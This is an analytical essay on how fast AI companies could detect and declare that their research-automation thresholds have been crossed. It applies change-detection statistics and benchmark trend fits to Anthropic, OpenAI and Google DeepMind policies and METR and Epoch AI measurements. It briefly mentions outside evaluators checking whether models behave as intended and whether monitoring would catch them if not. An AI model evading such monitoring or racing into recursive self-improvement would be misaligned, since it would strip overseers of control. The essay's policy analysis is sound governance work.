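Suppose a monthly figure follows a bell curve, and the change raises its mean by one standard deviation. If x is the distance from the old mean in standard deviations, the logarithm in the formula is x − 0.5. Before the change, x averages 0, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 a month and stays near zero. After the change, x averages 1, so the total rises by 0.5 a month on average. This average gain, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the information that each observation carries. For a bell curve, it equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard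 deviations.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer climb. In 1971 Gary Lorden made this precise, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes. He fixed a minimum for the average time between false alarms and asked which method then has the shortest expected delay in the worst case. CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

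expected delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

where log is the natural logarithm. With 0.5 of information a month, one false alarm per 100 months gives 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9 months of delay. One false alarm per 20 months gives 3.0 / 0.5, or about 6 months. The table adds a smaller and a larger shift.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per month | Delay at one false alarm per 20 months | Delay at one per 100 months |
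|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 24 months | 37 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months |

These delays are rough. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) states the result for the limit in which the time between false alarms grows without bound. At the short intervals used here, the result overstates the delay. For CUSUM with a shift of one standard deviation, a closer calculation gives roughly 6 and 3.5 months instead of 9 and 6, but the trade-off between delay and false alarms is the same.

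Because the formula contains a logarithm, a modest cut in delay makes false alarms much more frequent. Cutting the delay from 9 months to 6 raises the rate from one false alarm per 100 months of expansion to one per 20. The United States had 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021. Over that period, the slower rule would have produced about eight false alarms and the faster rule about 40, so most of the faster rule's signals would have been wrong.

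Once a rule makes the best use of its data, it can become faster only by allowing more false alarms or by using better data. The delay is inversely proportional to the information in each observation, so two independent series with 0.5 of information each carry 1.0 together and halve the delay of either one alone. This is one reason to combine unemployment and vacancies, which the government measures in separate surveys. More frequent observations also shorten the delay, which gives monthly economic data an advantage over data from AI models released several months apart.

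The formula assumes that the analyst knows how the figures behave before and after the change. In 2024 the Sahm rule gave a false alarm because the reasons for rising unemployment had changed, and its past record could not show how likely that was. Michaillat's algorithm, which also used data on job vacancies, gave a false alarm too. Sahm herself avoided the mistake because she considered immigration and the effects of the pandemic, which the rule leaves out.

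## What AI developers' thresholds require before they can be called crossed

Recession rules like Sahm's specify in advance which figure to watch and how far it must move. AI developers' thresholds for research automation leave most of this unspecified, but their wording implies a minimum declaration lag. The table gives this minimum for Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

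| Threshold | What has to be true | Shortest possible lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | None |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Capabilities advance at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, or Anthropic expects them to | None if expected, up to 12 months if observed over a full year |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
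| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Several months" |

"None" means only that a threshold's wording contains no waiting period. A company would still need time to gather evidence and debate whether models could replace its whole research staff, because it couldn't test this by sending the staff home for a day.

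### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic has reworded its acceleration threshold twice since February 2026, and each version implies a different declaration date. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Read literally, that takes a year to observe. If the pace jumps from its old level to r times that level, a one-year window first contains two years' worth of progress after

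12 / (r − 1) months

That is 12 months at double speed, six at triple speed and three at five times the old speed.

In April 2026, version 3.1 ruled out reading the threshold as a doubling of researchers' productivity. That reading would have allowed a much earlier declaration, because a company can survey its staff within weeks of giving them a new model, and productivity doubles well before the pace of progress does. If the productivity uplift doubled every year, the gap would be about 17 months by Redwood Research's formula. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic could have declared the threshold crossed in April 2026, based on the uplift its staff reported for Mythos Preview.

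The current wording, version 3.4, covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic therefore no longer has to wait a year, and could even declare the threshold crossed before the event date. But the policy does not state how confident the company must be in its forecast. Two people who agree on all the evidence could reasonably give dates a year apart if one accepts a forecast and the other waits to see the models.

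The baseline has changed too. Anthropic now compares the new pace both with the pace it would have expected and with the fastest progress it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This is a higher baseline than the average over 2018 to 2024. If the fastest such period ran at 1.5 times that average, progress would now have to reach three times the average. But the three-generation minimum applies only to the baseline, so the policy allows Anthropic to compare one unusually good model with an average over three older ones, which would produce false alarms.

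Anthropic's standard for causation is relatively low. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation and not to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. Proving causation could take many months, so requiring only plausibility probably shortens the lag more than any other part of the wording.

In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude cases where AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI help doubles it back to where it was. The progress multiplier is 2, but the trend is unchanged. Anthropic's reason for excluding this case is that the trend might continue if the slowdown kept offsetting the help from AI. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster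 and faster. Anthropic concedes that this has been hard to define in a usable way.

That choice is defensible but risky. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, for example, progress would jump to double speed at once. The AI systems responsible would already have been in use for some time, so the company would start its deliberations late.

Anthropic also decides for itself when the threshold is crossed. Its October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt counted against the company. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met once Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt can delay the declaration.

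The public may find out even later. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. Each report needs to cover the company's models only up to a cutoff date, which can be as much as 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it promises an analysis within 30 days of that determination, however long the determination took.

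Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed a year late, it may have lost that lead before the commitment applies.

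### OpenAI's fivefold speedup

OpenAI sets the High level at the point where self-improvement may be starting to speed up, to give itself time to prepare for the Critical level. If a good assistant is worth at most one extra researcher, the High level corresponds to an uplift of at most 2 and a progress multiplier of at most about 1.3. OpenAI could reach the High level without a visible change in its pace.

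The Critical level has far heavier consequences, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Either of two indicators is enough to reach this level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which the framework does not define further. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

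A fivefold speedup is much harder to reach than a doubling. Under Redwood Research's formula, a progress multiplier of 5 requires algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 34, compared with 5.3 for a doubling. The formula is rough, and this calculation applies it well beyond its intended range. It also uses a different baseline from OpenAI, which compares progress with 2024. Companies have added compute and staff since then. If those additions alone had doubled the pace, AI would need to contribute only another factor of 2.5, or an uplift of about 8.5. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then count the model as "causing" the fivefold speedup.

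OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks contain no such waiting period, and the company can apply them quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model did. The lagging indicator for self-improvement would have required a wait of several months, even with perfect evidence from the first day.

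### Does the test come three years too late?

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the lagging indicator allows roughly three years' worth of progress before OpenAI has to stop. That estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that progress jumps immediately to five times its normal pace and stays there.

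On those assumptions the answer is two and a half years, since 6 × 5 = 30 months. Three years would be right if the pace first took two months to climb steadily from 1 to 5, because those two months would add another six months' worth of progress. The result also depends on what "several" means. Three months would allow 15 months of progress, and four months would allow 20. Six months of progress would have happened anyway, so the speedup accounts for two years.

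These corrections matter less than the assumption, which favours OpenAI, that progress stays at five times the old pace during the six months of waiting. The post's author expects it to keep accelerating. If the pace doubled every six months, it would go from five to ten times the old pace during the wait, and those six months would contain about 3.6 years of progress at the old pace. At the same rate of acceleration, going from twice the old pace to five times would take about eight months and add another 26 months' worth of progress. Anthropic's threshold could in principle apply at the start of those eight months, while OpenAI's waiting period would begin at the end of them.

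OpenAI could answer that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, because a superhuman research agent would trigger the halt first. The post argues that this leading indicator also comes too late, since a model that does AI research better than the best humans is already the thing to worry about. It also points out that the framework gives no benchmark or method for recognising such a model. This second objection is stronger, because a company that disagrees internally about whether its agent is superhuman may well end up waiting for the lagging indicator.

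The post is less convincing when it argues that a fivefold acceleration might lie within measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithms for pre-training, the first main stage of training a model, take to double in efficiency. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. If an analyst had two estimates with intervals this wide and independent errors, one from before a speedup and one from after, a measured fivefold acceleration would mean a true acceleration of between about 2.2 and 11. That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that nothing changed. A measured doubling would mean anything from about 0.9 to 4.5, which doesn't rule that out. Measurement error is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the post holds up as the better example, than for OpenAI's fivefold one.

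In practice both companies would have worse data than this. An estimate from a few months of models would have a wider interval. The post also notes that recent advances have come largely from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools, where measurement is poorer. The post is right that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" or explained how to tell whether two such improvements are equivalent. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of risk is that it be measurable, yet the company describes this risk as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

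### The case for waiting several months

OpenAI has good reasons to require that a speedup last before it counts the threshold as crossed. Release dates are a poor guide to the pace of development, because a company that delays one model for testing and releases it shortly before the next will seem to have produced a generation in weeks. A new training method can produce one large gain and then no more. A false alarm would also force OpenAI to halt development while its competitors continued.

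Requiring the speedup to persist guards against this with a fairly short wait. Suppose that one generation in ten looks five times faster than it is, just by luck. If these errors are independent, three in a row would happen once in a thousand times. At four weeks per generation, three generations take about three months, which is a reasonable reading of "several".

But a fixed number of months is a clumsy way to require persistence, because larger changes stand out from ordinary variation sooner, as the formula for detection delay showed. In 2020, the NBER committee could let the recession's depth make up for its short duration. OpenAI's wording has no similar flexibility, so a tenfold speedup has to last as many months as a fivefold one, with twice as much progress in the meantime.

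Counting generations would work better. Three consecutive generations take 12 weeks at five times the 2024 pace and six weeks at ten times. Either way, OpenAI would declare the threshold crossed after progress that would have taken 60 weeks, or about 14 months, at the 2024 pace. That is still a lot, but the amount would no longer grow with the speed of progress. This requires defining a generation, which OpenAI needs to do anyway.

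### Who decides, and under which rules

OpenAI uses a Capabilities Report to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and advises the company's leadership, which can reject the advice. A board committee oversees the decisions.

The LessWrong post objects that OpenAI is certifying itself. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 documentation lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. Their announced work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring and safeguards would catch them if they did not. None of it measures how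 much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so the objection still stands for the self-improvement threshold.

The post also criticizes the framework for letting OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. The clause affects the consequences of a declaration rather than its timing, but a company that can relax those consequences has less reason to delay declaring a threshold crossed.

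In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not appear to have published the new version yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and mentions that a framework to codify this is in preparation. Under such a rule, it would matter less when a threshold was declared crossed, because OpenAI would have to make a safety case for every run, whether or not the model had crossed one.

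### Thresholds that are quicker to check

In late November OpenAI proposed that developers share a set of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual next token)

A model that typically gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A company can compute perplexity on the day training ends, so a threshold based on it would need no waiting period. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) connects OpenAI's proposal to an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on which improvements in monitoring they need before crossing each threshold.

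Perplexity measures a model's level of capability, and mostly what it learned in pre-training, so it could miss gains from post-training that make a model much more useful as a researcher. It also doesn't show why a model improved. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to cover both post-training gains and the causes of improvement.

The LessWrong post proposes a different measure of level, METR's 50% time horizon, with a halt when it reaches two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The author admits the exact length is arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment that an independent body checks. In May 2026, the post estimated that the limit was about two years away, assuming a doubling time of 3.5 months.

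This would be easier to enforce than either company's acceleration threshold, though somebody would have to build test tasks that take people months and pay people to do them for comparison. It would also measure AI's ability rather than acceleration. The forecasters in METR's survey doubted that AI of roughly this ability would bring a threefold acceleration by 2029. If they are right, a halt at two months would probably come before any large speedup. People who want an early warning will welcome that, but people who think only an actual acceleration justifies a halt will call it a false alarm.

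Google DeepMind tries to get early warning without moving the threshold itself. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has two critical capability levels for machine-learning research. One applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level specifies neither a number nor a period, so it does not imply an earliest date for declaring it reached. The acceleration must already have happened, so Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, could not declare the level reached based on a forecast.

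Below its critical levels, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. A model that passes an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level, but might reach it before the next round of testing. The margin therefore has to cover all the progress a model could make between tests, plus the progress made while the company responds:

margin ≥ monthly progress × (months between tests + months to respond)

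If a capability score rises two points a month, tests are three months apart and a response takes another three months, the alert threshold needs to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If progress then doubles in speed, the score will rise 12 points in only three months and could cross the critical level before the company has finished responding. An alert threshold for AI research automation therefore needs a wider margin than the current pace suggests, because the danger is that such automation will speed up progress.

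Even a milestone of level can be slow to settle if people agree on it only after its effects appear. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of Kokotajlo and Lifland, uses a milestone called the automated coder, an AI system that could do all of a leading AI company's coding work and so replace all its coders. Because the definition says "could", the milestone is reached as soon as the system has this ability, even if the company still employs coders. But the evidence that would convince a sceptic is a company that actually runs without human coders, and companies may keep their coders long after they need them, out of caution or because the coders now supervise AI. One objection to the definition is therefore that disputes about whether the milestone has been reached will be settled only long afterwards. A controlled trial could settle them sooner, by having AI systems do all the coding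 on some projects while human coders work with AI on others. The trial would still take a few months, because hidden mistakes need time to surface.

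## Detecting a change in the speed of AI progress

Before anyone can call an acceleration threshold crossed, they have to show that AI capabilities are advancing faster than they used to. The usual method is to look for a bend in a trend. An analyst plots the record capability scores against time, fits one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. If the two lines have to meet, the equation is

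score(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

where k is the date of the bend, or breakpoint. Before k the last term is zero, and scores rise by b points a year. After k they rise by b + c points a year, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. The analyst can fix k in advance or try many dates and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors.

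A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that anything changed. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it can follow more of the noise, so the analyst also has to show that the bend improves the fit by more than noise alone would.

### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this method to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and April 8, 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. (Epoch AI's headline figure of 90% matches its first version of the fit, before it corrected the way the two lines joined.)

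Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better by a factor of about 13 on one and about 6 on the other. These factors are probably a little too high, because trying thousands of dates for the bend gave the bent line many chances to fit noise, but they are still decent evidence that the pace changed.

The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI refitted the lines on random resamples of its data and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. One reason is that only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint. Four of those date from before 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that scores for that period are very uncertain. After GPT-4 set a record of 125.8 in March 2023, no model beat it for almost a year,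 until Claude 3 Opus did by less than a point. The early records typically lie about 4 points from the fitted line, compared with 1.6 points for the later ones.

Epoch AI's data run to December 17, 2025, and Aigazine's *AI capability scores jump 89% faster since April 2024* had reported the finding by December 25. The declaration lag was therefore about 20 months, close to the longest the NBER has taken to declare any turning point. Given the uncertainty about when the change happened, the lag was between 16 and 33 months.

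Waiting for data explains only part of this. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, when the record would have been about 135 if the old pace had continued from the breakpoint. But Epoch AI had not yet developed the index, and it published the underlying method, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, only in late 2025. It also calculated o1's score using benchmark results that an analyst in December 2024 would not have had. Even with that score, a careful analyst would have wanted to see the next few models, because o1 was a single strong model of a new kind.

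### A bend or a jump

The new kind of model was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a one-off improvement raises the trend line without necessarily making it steeper. An analyst who fits separate lines to the data before and after the change, but requires them to meet, cannot represent a jump and may report a change in slope instead.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a harder test than checking the fit to past data, because a curve that has only fitted the noise in that data will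 predict badly.

On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models showed a jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real change.

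Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent model releases could explain its results, since they make records arrive in quicker succession, which can look like faster progress. It repeated the analysis with daily values filled in between releases, and its main conclusions held.

Dating the change is harder than showing that there was one. Epoch AI put the acceleration in METR's time horizon at October 2024. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March of that year, and notes that the first model built to reason at length was not released until September. Several models without this ability were already on the faster trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that its single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous. If this change was gradual, it has no exact date, and any lag in detecting it can only be measured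 approximately.

A more basic worry is that equal steps on the vertical axis may not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily as large as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating one. The essay also suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may have both changed slope in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw, since models influence which benchmarks people build.

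The first point is correct but less serious than it seems. An analyst looking for a change needs a scale on which progress used to be steady, and can then check whether it still is. The second point is more serious. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up in those fields but not in others.

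### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon at least has a natural unit, and a simple measure of its speed is the number of days it takes to double. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days. In January 2026, METR published a new table with doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Part of the drop from 207 to 89 came from new tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the older tasks to 3.5 on the newer ones, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9. Because the models came out 877 days apart, the doubling time between them fell from about 187 days to about 148, although neither model had changed.

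The starting year also affects the measured trend. In METR's older figures, the horizon barely grew between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, whose horizon was 6.6 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this lull, so it looks steeper than one that includes it. The speedup since 2024 may well be real, but the 89-day figure describes progress over one period and doesn't show that AI has permanently reached that pace.

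In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If horizons had been doubling every 89 days, cutting the latest model's horizon by that much would lengthen the estimated doubling time to about 93 days when measured over two years, but to about 106 days when measured over only the last six months. Such revisions most distort estimates based on the newest models, which an analyst needs to detect a speedup early.

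### One company's slope ratio

Anthropic has the most reason to measure its own pace of progress, since its policy contains a threshold for doubling that pace. In April 2026, it published slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview based on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic placed the breakpoint at each of its three previous models in turn and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is wide because there were few models after the break. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the breakpoint is Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the second case, Mythos Preview is the only model on the new line, so the slope depends entirely on one score and one date. The date is debatable because Anthropic published the results on April 7 but had been using an early version of the model internally since February 24. Counting from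 February would make the new line even steeper.

Anthropic tested whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the whole index as of each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. This second test checks whether the newest model always looks like the start of a new trend until its successors arrive. If the method had found an acceleration at every release, there would be no reason to believe the latest finding. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. It attributed the bend to human research.

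Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its records up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, well within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview led because it was a larger model.

This is a reasonable reading, though Opus 4.7 was a weak test of whether the speedup would last. It came too soon after Mythos Preview for that model to have been of much use in its development, and it belonged to a different class of models. It also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it did not set a record. Neither did the next model in its class, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, from May, reports that it did not advance the company's capability frontier beyond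 Mythos Preview.

The results became less reassuring in July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model a score of 162.1, the first in the Opus class above the old trend. This was nominally the highest score Anthropic had measured, but Claude Mythos 5 had scored 161.3 and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio and did not see a further change of slope, though it called the picture inconclusive.

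METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's main measurement, which is that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

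That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

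Unlike the public, METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Secrecy therefore makes the declaration lag longer for outsiders than for the company. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

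If the change began in October 2025, Anthropic saw the first sign of it after six months, and METR published an independent estimate after 13 months. Even then, Anthropic had not settled how the result compared with its threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised a report on that comparison in the coming weeks.

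METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it starts at about the same time as Epoch AI's faster trend. The "historical rate" that Anthropic has roughly doubled is therefore already the faster rate. If both ratios are right, Anthropic's models are improving about 3.5 times as fast as frontier models did before April 2024. This figure is rough because the two indexes are not directly comparable, but it shows how a later baseline can hide earlier speedups.

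### When models outgrow the tests

Rapid progress also wears out the instruments for measuring it. Item response theory, the method behind the ECI, gives the chance p that a model solves a question as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one answer adds about θ is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of solving and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time, which is 13 times less. If all the questions were that easy, the margin of error on θ would be about 3.6 times as wide.

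Anthropic had too few hard benchmarks to score Mythos Preview precisely, and the company's later scores also have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, which is about eight months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. The score alone therefore cannot show whether the model was ahead of or behind that pace.

METR considers time horizons above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview has reached that limit. The estimates became imprecise well before then. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The interval spans three and a half doublings, or about ten months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

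The estimates can also be biased near the limit. Once models complete nearly all the tasks, even a much better model can score only slightly higher, so progress appears to slow when it may be speeding up. Anthropic uses its index to rule out acceleration, and could do so wrongly if it overlooked this limit.

The remedy is to keep adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 since, seven of which also feed into the ECI. But each new benchmark changes the fit. Anthropic recalculates all its scores whenever it updates its data, so a model's score may differ from one system card to the next. Anthropic reports that these shifts have stayed well within its margins of error, but those margins are wide. Hard tests also take time to make, especially if researchers have to time people on tasks that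 take days.

### How soon could a doubling show?

A simplified calculation gives a lower limit on the delay. Suppose an analyst knows the old trend exactly and the date the pace changed. After the change, scores rise Δ points a month faster, so a model released t months after the change should score Δ·t points above the old trend. Each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, and a new record arrives every τ months.

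After T months, there have been about T/τ new records. If the analyst fits a line through them that starts from the old trend at the date of the change, the variance of the estimated extra slope is approximately 3σ²τ/T³. The analyst declares a change once the extra slope is z standard errors above zero. Setting Δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

T = (3z²σ²τ / Δ²)^(1/3)

As an illustration, take a baseline of 1.25 ECI points a month, or 15 a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. If the speed doubles, Δ is also 1.25. Assume an error of σ = 1.5 points, a record every τ = 1.6 months, and a strict standard of z = 3. Then

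T = (3 × 9 × 2.25 × 1.6 / 1.5625)^(1/3) = 62.2^(1/3) ≈ 4.0 months

If records came at 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 months, the second would fall just short of the standard and the third would pass it easily. The assumed error is similar to the scatter of Epoch AI's records since April 2024. The next table gives T for other speedups and for an error twice as large.

| New speed, compared with the old | T if σ = 1.5 | T if σ = 3 |
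|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.8 months | 14.0 months |
| 2 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 times | 2.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 5 times | 1.6 months | 2.5 months |

Because of the cube root, halving the measurement error cuts the delay by only 37%. In the CUSUM examples, every month of economic data was equally informative, but here later models are more informative because they lie further from the old line.

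Four months is a lower bound, because a real analyst would know less than the one assumed here. An analyst who does not know whether the new trend began with a jump has to estimate both its starting level and its slope from the new models. This makes the variance of the slope estimate four times as large and raises T to 6.3 months. If the date of the change is also unknown, the analyst has to test every possible date, which creates more chances of a false alarm and so requires a stricter threshold. At z = 4, T becomes 7.6 months. Uncertainty about the old slope would increase T further.

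The formula also assumes that the errors in different models' scores are independent. In practice, a set of benchmarks that overstates one model's ability will often overstate that of its successors, which share much of its training. Averaging over more models does not remove an error they have in common.

A single company has fewer records, and they are often noisier. Anthropic's interval for Opus 5 implies an error of about 2.4 points. The formula gives about 13 months with that error, z = 4, an unknown starting level and an assumed record every three months. That is also the time between October 2025 and METR's report, but the match is partly luck, since other plausible inputs would have given anything from eight months to well over a year.

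A test also has to last long enough to record the change. A set of tasks with room for two more doublings of the time horizon lasts about six months if each doubling takes 89 days. If progress doubles in speed, the tasks last only three months, which is less than the four months in the illustration. Test makers who want to detect an acceleration therefore need tasks far beyond current models' abilities before it starts.

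## Establishing that AI caused the speedup

A steeper trend shows that a company's progress sped up, but not why. More computing power, more staff or one good human idea can steepen the trend as much as AI can. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires a plausible case that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires that a model caused the speedup.

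Hiring and chips alone could double the pace. By Redwood Research's formula, a company that doubles both its research staff and the compute they use improves its algorithms 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. If it also scales up its training runs twice as fast as before, the total is

(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 2) = 2

The slope ratio would be 2 with no help from AI at all.

Pauses can instead hide a speedup. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 over safety concerns. If AI has doubled a company's pace but the company stops training for six weeks of a six-month measuring period, it makes nine months' worth of progress in six months, and the measured ratio is 1.5 instead of 2. The real pauses covered only part of each company's training, so their effect was probably smaller. Still, Anthropic uses its overall pace to rule out acceleration by AI, and that method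 is least reliable in a period with pauses.

### Human ideas and earlier models

In April 2026, Anthropic measured a slope ratio of at least 1.86 for Mythos Preview and had to decide whether AI was responsible. It concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, for four reasons: staff credited the gains to human research, the increase in slope reflected help from earlier models, a fourfold uplift does not double progress, and early claims of AI discoveries had proved less significant when examined.

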